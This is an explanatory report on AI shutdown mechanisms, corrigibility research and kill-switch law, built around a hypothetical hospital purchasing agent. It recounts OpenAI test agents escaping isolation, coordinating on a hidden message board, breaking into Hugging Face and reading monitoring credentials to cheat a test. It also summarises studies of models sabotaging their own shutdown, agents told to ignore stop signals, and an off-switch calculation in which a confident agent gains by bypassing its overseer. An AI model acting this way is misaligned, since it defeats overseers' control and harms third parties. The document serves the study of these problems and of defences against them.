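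Frequent warnings cause alert fatigue, in which people begin to dismiss warnings without considering them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computerized drug safety warnings and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) judged that about 53% of the dismissals they studied were appropriate, but the rest included warnings that deserved a response.

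Evidence about how people supervise AI agents is newer and comes largely from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This figure alone can't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully. If 10 out of 1,000 requests were harmful, users who approved 93% would refuse 70, which could include all of the harmful requests or none.

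Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This could be a better use of attention, but Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions either group caught.

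For the hospital, this evidence favours asking for fewer approvals and making each one easier to judge. A useful screen would show how the order differs from a normal one, the independent evidence for it, the time left to decide, and what happens if nobody answers. It would let the approver approve or refuse the order, change the quantity, pause the agent, or call for help. The hospital could also plant faulty orders among the requests, as it would to test a software validator, and count how many the approvers catch.

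### Half-finished orders

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. A train can usually reach one by stopping on the track, but an aircraft has to land first. The purchasing agent is more like the aircraft, because the wards keep using gloves after it stops ordering them.

The effect of a shutdown also depends on which steps the agent has finished. Suppose the agent is moving the hospital's glove order from supplier 9 to supplier 12. If it cancels the old order first and someone stops it before it places the new one, no gloves are on the way. If it places the new order first and someone stops it before it cancels the old one, the hospital has two orders. Placing the new order first is safer because a shortage of gloves could delay an operation, while a surplus is only a nuisance.

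Designers can look for this problem by listing the steps of each job and checking what happens if the agent stops after each one. Where no order of steps is safe, software can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. This works well inside the hospital's own database, but a supplier can't reverse a delivery as easily once the lorry is loaded, and the hospital may have to send the goods back and pay a fee.

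To stop the purchasing agent safely, the enforcement point would block new orders, and the software would finish or reverse any transaction in progress. The software would then give the clerk a list of open orders, payments due and standing orders with the suppliers. The clerk needs this list quickly, because deliveries of saline on a standing order will continue even if the hospital no longer wants them. If software compiles the list from the suppliers' confirmations, the list won't depend on the stopped agent's memory.

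### When the monitor goes silent

When a monitor crashes or loses its connection, a system can fail closed and stop acting, as ARYA Labs' safety kernel does, or fail open and keep acting. Buildings use both approaches, since a fire exit should unlock when the power fails and a bank vault should stay shut.

Suppose the hospital's monitor is unavailable 1% of the time, about seven hours a month, and the agent places 10,000 orders a month. If orders arrive evenly, failing closed delays about 100 of them. Failing open sends those 100 unchecked, and if 1% of orders are wrong, about one bad order gets through. On these figures, failing open looks attractive for cheap, routine supplies.

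The calculation assumes that outages are unrelated to bad conduct, which can be badly wrong. In the OpenAI incident, heavy activity by the agents brought down an internal service. If an agent caught in a loop sends thousands of orders and overwhelms the monitor, failing open removes the check when the hospital most needs it.

The hospital could instead have the enforcement point allow routine orders of saline and gloves up to $2,000 a day during an outage, and hold large orders and orders to new suppliers. Someone would review the unchecked orders afterwards. The enforcement point also needs to detect when the monitor has stopped sending signals. For example, it could expect a signal every ten seconds and treat 30 seconds without one as a failure. A shorter limit would stop purchases after every network fault, and a longer one would let more orders through unchecked.

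The people a system alerts may also fail to respond. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test run if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. Stopping by default is sensible there because ending a test run mainly wastes computing time. If a hospital's on-call clerk missed a page because their phone was dead, the hospital would probably prefer to hold only the large orders and call someone else.

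### Why there is no single plug

Stopping all copies of a widely used model could take an operator days, because the model runs on many machines. The Indian Express (2026) points out that AI companies spread their systems across data centres around the world, with backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage. Those backups would also keep the work going if someone cut the power as an emergency stop.

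Some models also run outside the developer's data centres. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on mobile devices, laptops, physical networks and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. A developer can refuse requests to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. This is a practical difficulty for the American bills that would require kill switches, regardless of who is allowed to use them.

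Other services may depend on the same model. If a developer stopped the model behind the purchasing agent, this might also disable the hospital's appointment system and a supplier's delivery planning. The hospital could then lose its automated purchasing and its supplier's help at the same time. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that organisations should list the models their important processes rely on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advised them to look for alternative models so that they don't depend on a single provider.

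Hackers who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could use it to cause an outage, as The Indian Express notes. Requiring two people to authorise a full shutdown would reduce this risk but slow down a real emergency stop. A hospital might let any clerk pause the agent and require two people only for stronger measures.

### Knight Capital and trading halts

Financial markets have more experience stopping fast software. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in its 2013 order against the firm.

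Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened, that server began running an old function that kept sending orders after it should have stopped. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The firm also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order.

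The staff's first attempt to fix the fault made it worse, because they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to run the old function too. Stopping the whole routing system would have been more drastic, but safer while nobody understood the fault. Even then, Knight would have had to sell billions of dollars in unwanted shares, probably at a loss.

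Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops all US stock trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. People agree on the thresholds and restart rules in advance, so nobody has to debate them in a panic. A market-wide halt would not have saved Knight, because the firm was losing money without making the whole market fall.

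A badly chosen threshold can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if it fell 7%. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could prevent it, which pushed prices towards the threshold.

Trading halts work because orders have to pass through exchanges that follow the same rules. A developer has similar control over models on its own servers, where it can block every customer's requests. But requests to different developers' models, or to copies that people run themselves, don't pass through a common point where they could all be blocked.

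### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, but meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around these limits and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

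About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and most of the others on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
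| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
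| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked new runs of the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI reported all work on the research model's family shut down and locked the weights |
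| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down a version it had missed |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its detection system used a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The investigators then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

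The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response and had found the address of an OpenAI service in its evidence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's public announcement.

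OpenAI is not known to have ended the attack with an emergency stop. Many of the agents' runs finished around the start of 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why the runs finished. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's alarms and decisions comes from OpenAI. It limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June through 13 July and to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the main dates of the attack, but not the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

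### Whether OpenAI lacked a switch or an alarm

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it found both the unexpected activity and the test that had caused it. In the terms used by Chin and colleagues, sensing had worked, but the decision failed because the staff could have recommended stopping the test and did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings during this period and failed to act on others.

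The people handling the July outage also lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response were not aware of the message board or its significance, and that some early signals should have led to action sooner. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they knew about without understanding that agents were working together.

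OpenAI had no timely alarm during the attack. It already had a monitor that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied, after improving the monitor to recognise the same kinds of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June.

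On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stopped runs. During that time, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends, as did much of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its own system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

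A better kill switch would have helped most after the attack, when OpenAI had to find every copy of the model. Ten days passed between the first stopped runs and the discovery of the missed version. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt tests across the whole company by task, type of work or type of agent. It locked the model's weights instead of deleting them, but even this hindered the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

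The new response rules address the failed decision more directly. Once staff are paged about a severe alert, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had paged someone at once, the pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule will also interrupt legitimate tests whenever staff can't explain a false alarm in time, but that is reasonable when the work can resume later.

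OpenAI is also clarifying who may approve a restart. The tests that led to the break-in resumed on 7 July, two days after the company took the compromised service offline. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July.

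## Whether a kill switch depends on the system's cooperation

Revoking a password or ending a process works without any decision by the agent. If the enforcement point refuses every order, the purchasing agent cannot buy anything, whatever it does next. Developers may also call a message telling the agent to stop buying a kill switch, but the message works only if the agent reads it and complies.

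A kill switch that acts on hardware, credentials or processes can still fail if the agent acts before anyone uses it. An agent with access to the switch could disable it. Tamperproof enforcement protects against that, but an agent that writes the reports staff rely on could still leave out whatever would have made them use the switch.

Some systems pose neither problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. For an agent with email, passwords and some understanding of how the hospital works, shutdown may also depend on what the agent is trying to achieve.

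### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal.
2. It expects to serve that goal better if it keeps running.
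3. It knows that people could shut it down, and it can change the chance that they do.
4. Nothing else it cares about counts against interfering.

If all four are true, the agent will interfere whenever the drawbacks are small enough. A purchasing agent that expects the shelves to empty without it would have the same reason to stay on as it has to answer suppliers' emails, which is to keep the shelves stocked.

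Thornley proves three theorems that make this reasoning more precise. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 30% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The first theorem implies that an agent that even slightly prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering and doesn't mind having interfered. The agent must also have orderly preferences and be able to think one step ahead, but it doesn't have to maximise a numerical score.

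An agent with no preference about shutdown would have no such reason to interfere, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent is unlikely to lack such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it can compare any two outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. In the rest, it prefers one of the runs, so it has a reason to influence the button.

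The third theorem concerns interference that requires the agent to give something up. Suppose an agent would rather find 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow than 6 on each day. Suppose it would also rather find 6 on each day than find 6 today and shut down tomorrow. It must then prefer finding 5 today and 8 tomorrow to finding 6 today and shutting down tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to still be running tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more. This is a problem for designers, because an agent with no patience would be of little use.

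### Objections to the premises

Language models may not pursue goals in the way the first premise requires. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that some philosophers dispute whether AI agents are well described as maximising anything. Thornley's argument requires only that agents act as if they had preferences. Even so, the trading agents did not pursue their assigned goal single-mindedly, since they abandoned it after reading a few emails.

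The second premise is weaker for an agent with several goals. Thorstad points out that staying on may serve one goal and damage another, such as respect for people's wishes. The premise also depends on what the goal is. If the purchasing agent's goal is a full storeroom, and it predicts that a competent clerk will take over, shutdown would do little harm to that goal.

Some researchers defend the second premise by counting possible goals. Thorstad discusses an argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who imagine a trained agent in a situation unlike any in its training. Many sets of rewards fit the training equally well. For each set that favours shutdown in the new situation, they can construct others that favour carrying on, by swapping the rewards of two outcomes. If training is equally likely to produce any of these sets, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

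Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to earlier work by Turner and colleagues that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour is poor evidence of what the agent itself will do. This is a good objection to counting, but it relies on training carrying over sensibly to new cases, and the experiments on goal misgeneralisation show that it sometimes does not.

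Whether the third premise holds depends largely on the deployment. The hospital can make the premise false for the switch itself by denying the agent's accounts access to it. Stopping the agent from influencing the people who decide when to use the switch is harder, because the hospital uses the agent partly to inform them.

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley concerns the fourth premise. Thorstad argues that when the head of procurement orders an agent to stop, the order is itself evidence, and a sensible agent should raise its estimate of the harm that continuing would do. An agent that also gives weight to people's wishes will count disobedience as a drawback of continuing. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but doubts that anyone could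 confirm that the dislike was general and strong enough, because developers still can't reliably predict or explain how their systems behave.

In tests, some current models have interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad summarises a study of 13 models by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which the three most capable did so in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer.

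Thorstad is examining whether an AI would resist shutdown when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, and he concludes that these results are weak evidence on that question. A hospital has the more ordinary worry that its agent may treat a stop order as an obstacle to an unfinished job. The tests suggest this can happen when nobody has said whether the order or the job takes priority. The mandate should therefore say that a stop order outranks every purchase, but the result for Grok 4 shows why the hospital shouldn't rely on the mandate alone.

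### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

A designer could try to remove the agent's reason to interfere by making shutdown worth something to it. Soares and colleagues show that the size of the reward is critical. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 from normal work:

- If shutting down on command is worth 2, the agent gains by preventing the command.
- If it is worth 15, the agent gains by causing the command, and might do something alarming to get it.
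- If it is worth 10, the agent gains nothing either way, until its prospects change and the two values no longer match.

A technique called utility indifference keeps the values equal by recalculating the reward as the agent acts. It removes the simple incentives above but gives the agent a reason to have its own button pressed after bad news. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. Under utility indifference, the agent values each plan by what happens when the button isn't pressed. It can therefore raise a plan's value by building a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values the plan at 10, as though the device could prevent tails.

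The technique also gives the agent no reason to make the systems it creates obedient. If the agent writes software to run building machinery, it won't accept even a small inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a stop signal. At the hospital, a purchasing agent could likewise stop on command but leave behind an ordering script that doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) therefore separates an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents have shut down.

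*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the more attractive outcome for the agent. If such an agent escaped control and reached its own off switch, it would shut itself down, ending the danger. The agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

Thornley's second theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Another approach is to drop that assumption and give the agent preferences only between runs of equal length, so that it would have no reason to lengthen or shorten a run. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in this way to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each run length, and they chose between lengths almost at random.

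Thorstad objects that such agents are less useful. In one example, an agent can extend a game from two steps to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to do this, but a fully neutral one does it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. Whether neutrality is worth this loss of usefulness depends on how likely agents are to avoid shutdown without it, which is in doubt given the objections above.

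### The off-switch game

An agent may also accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision by an agent that wants to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly how. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

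Suppose the purchasing agent finds a large batch of discounted gloves. Buying them is worth +10 to the hospital if the wards can use them and −20 if they can't. The agent estimates a 60% chance that they can. Buying without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who always decides correctly would allow the purchase only if the wards could use the gloves, so deferring to that overseer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

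Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. A good purchase goes ahead in 80% of cases and a bad one in 20%, so deferring is worth:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

This is still the agent's best choice. But if the agent is 95% sure that the gloves are suitable, the ranking changes:

| Choice | Agent 60% sure | Agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
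| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to an overseer who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

The more confident agent does better, by its own calculation, if it bypasses the overseer. At 60% confidence, deferring is the best choice if the overseer errs less than about 43% of the time. At 95% confidence, that limit falls to about 9.5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They assume that a fallible overseer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who wrongly stops a +10 purchase 20% of the time would wrongly allow a −20 one only about 6% of the time. If the agent is 95% confident that the purchase is good, deferring would then be worth about 7.5, which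 is still less than acting alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and called the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

An agent can be right to bypass its overseer. If its 95% estimate is accurate, the hospital gains 1.1 on average when the agent bypasses the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. The danger comes from overconfidence. If the gloves are suitable only 60% of the time, an agent that believes the figure is 95% will buy them without asking, and the hospital will lose 2 on average instead of gaining 3.2. Making the agent doubt everything isn't a solution, because it would then be of little use.

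The result also requires the agent to aim at the person's benefit and to treat the person's decision as evidence about it. If the agent treats being switched off as a random event, it has no reason to wait for the person. The result further assumes that the game has one round, that the agent loses nothing by asking, and that the person is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

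Soares and colleagues had already raised the further problem that an agent can be uncertain about the wrong thing. They imagine a system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The system might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Learning from interruptions

Agents that learn by trial and error raise a separate concern, because each interruption could teach them to avoid the next. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. On half of its trips outside, it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and brings it in. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather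 have the boxes brought in.

An agent is safely interruptible if this bias disappears over time and the agent eventually chooses actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. In Q-learning, an action's value is calculated as if the agent will make the best available choice next, even if an interruption forces it to do something else. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but that a small change to Sarsa makes it so.

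The proofs for these two methods require a finite environment in which the agent can always return to any situation, and an agent that never stops exploring. The chance that a button press takes effect must also start below 100% and approach it gradually, because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from learning. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press works about 86% of the time at step 1,000 and 93% at step one million. A designer can choose a more reliable schedule, but the agent will then explore less in the situations where people interrupt it.

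Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily have the same property. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind. The hospital's agent won't learn from interruptions in this sense as long as its weights stay fixed, but it could if the vendor later trained a new version on its records.

An agent that behaves as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution, because the agent should then arrange its work to limit the disruption. For example, it could prepare the list of open orders that a clerk would need after a shutdown.

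### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an agent a few separate objectives in a fixed order of priority. If the hospital ranked obeying a stop order above filling the storeroom, no gain in stock could justify ignoring the order. With a single combined score, a large enough gain might outweigh the penalty for disobedience.

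Nayebi proves that the design is exactly corrigible, meaning that the agent accepts correction, in one round of an off-switch game where neither side has complete information. The guarantee is weaker for longer runs, including those in which the agent creates other agents. The probability of breaking any safety requirement then stays below a calculable limit, provided the agent has learned each objective to within a small error and plans almost optimally. One requirement is that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands, which utility indifference failed to ensure.

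The limit is useful only if the errors are small, and Nayebi identifies learning the objectives accurately as the main remaining problem. An agent that had learned to recognise stop orders only from the head of procurement might rank obedience first and still ignore one from a night manager. The hospital would have to test whether the agent recognises stop orders across varied examples, much as it would test whether the agent recognises approved suppliers.

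### Stop signals on web pages

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often agents comply with a signal to stop. Its "external kill switch" is text placed where an agent will read it, such as on a web page. The person placing it needs no access to the model, its instructions or the computer it runs on, so the switch works only if the agent complies.

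The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests across eight kinds of task, such as collecting personal data or spreading misinformation. They put the signal on the second page each agent visited. A run counted as a success if the agent stopped as soon as it saw the signal, before doing anything harmful. The main score leaves out runs in which the agent had already refused. If the agent refuses by itself in 20 out of 100 runs and stops at the signal in 40, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

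They compared four signals: AutoGuard, which is text chosen by an automated search, a handwritten command, a legal warning, and a string of characters computed to trigger refusals. They also tested each signal on GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 legitimate tasks:

| Signal | Average halt rate for harmful tasks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
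| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Computed string | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The best single result was 98.11%, for AutoGuard on a version of Grok 4.3 that could process images. Averages across all signals ranged from 8.9% for Gemma 4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between the top two signals, mean little. The rates are also upper limits, because the researchers made sure that every agent that got far enough would see the signal, while an agent on a real site might never open the page that contains it.

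Compliance fell sharply when the agents' own instructions told them to ignore such signals. AutoGuard's average dropped from 56.8% to 16.4%, and the handwritten command's from 62.9% to 7.7%. This is a serious weakness, since anyone who deploys a malicious agent can write its instructions.

The signals also stop far too many harmless agents. Suppose 10,000 GPT-5.2 agents visit a supplier's website and 1% of them are malicious. AutoGuard stopped about half of the harmful runs on this model, so it would halt about 50 of the 100 malicious agents, but it would also cut legitimate tasks completed from about 7,790 to 2,180. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the signals to sensitive pages, such as payment or bulk download pages, and call selective halting an open problem.

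A supplier that recognises an unwanted agent can instead refuse its requests on the supplier's own server. This doesn't require the agent to comply, but the agent can still try another supplier.

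## Who may order a shutdown

A supplier can refuse an agent's requests on its own server without anyone's permission. Stopping somebody else's system requires legal authority and a working shutdown control, which people with that authority often lack.

### Ability, right, duty and liability

At the hospital, the technician with the administrator's password can stop the purchasing agent, but only the head of procurement has the right to order a shutdown. No one has a duty to stop the agent unless a law, contract or hospital rule creates one. For example, a rule might require the clerk on shift to pause the agent after two unexplained alarms. Liability rules determine who is held responsible for a wrong decision. The clerk could stop a sound agent and leave the wards short of gloves, or leave a faulty one running.

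People sometimes don't stop a machine even when they are able and allowed to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and became trapped in its steps. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but riders walked past this one for more than 20 minutes, and the man died ten days later. American law generally doesn't require bystanders to help a stranger.

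Fear of liability can also keep people from acting. Suppose a clerk thinks an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, a needless stop costs the hospital $20,000, and ignoring a real fault costs $500,000. Stopping the agent wastes 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000 on average, while leaving it on costs 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000, so the hospital would want the clerk to stop it. But if the hospital disciplines clerks only for needless stops, clerks have a reason to leave the agent running. If it disciplines them only for missed faults, they will stop the agent even when the chance of a fault is 1%, where stopping costs about four times what it saves. Railways take a middle course. Passengers may use the emergency alarm but face a fine if they do so without reasonable cause.

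### An order under export law

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw its models without a law for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's public release. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users.

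Anthropic could stop the models, but it disputed the evidence for doing so. It argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the decision followed a transparent legal process. Anthropic then trained a filter against the weakness, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The government has not published the directive, so outsiders cannot check its legal basis or the evidence behind it.

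### Why most harmful systems kept running

To find out what stops AI systems that do harm, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez developed a method on 80 of its 1,480 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements using a procedure registered in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 for analysis.

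In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, software fix or lawsuit did not count. The other 241 stops came from the following sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

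Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the remaining 972 incidents. Perez counted a stop as usable if somebody could have activated it, either with a switch or with a legal power, so a working switch that nobody had the authority to use did not count. In 340 incidents, someone had a usable stop and did not use it. In the other 632, stopping the system was possible in principle, but nobody had a usable stop.

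Of those 632 incidents, 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. The pattern changes with the kind of system:

| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
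|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

For agents, the missing element was usually technical. But 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to draw firm conclusions about systems like the hospital's.

The finding about legal authority also depends on how Perez classified harms. Perez counted deepfakes and other harmful content on platforms as legal gaps because no law required anyone to remove them across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable filter would count many of them as technical gaps. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a usable stop existed, and Perez has no figure for how often they agreed on whether the gap was legal or technical.

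Stops were hard to distinguish from late reactions. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash counted as a stop, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child did not. The database also collects failures, so a switch that prevented harm would rarely appear in it. The 80% figure describes reported incidents and can't show how often shutdown mechanisms work.

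### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large developers to keep a working switch and would let the federal government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill would cover AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. The bill would not cover the hospital, but it might cover the developer of the model behind the hospital's agent.

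A covered company would need the ability to stop its model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The government could order any of these after one of four kinds of incident:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
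- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing" don't count. For all others, the procedure would be:

1. The company reports the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
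2. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary does not have to wait for the company's report.
3. The Secretary orders a response in proportion to the incident.
4. The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
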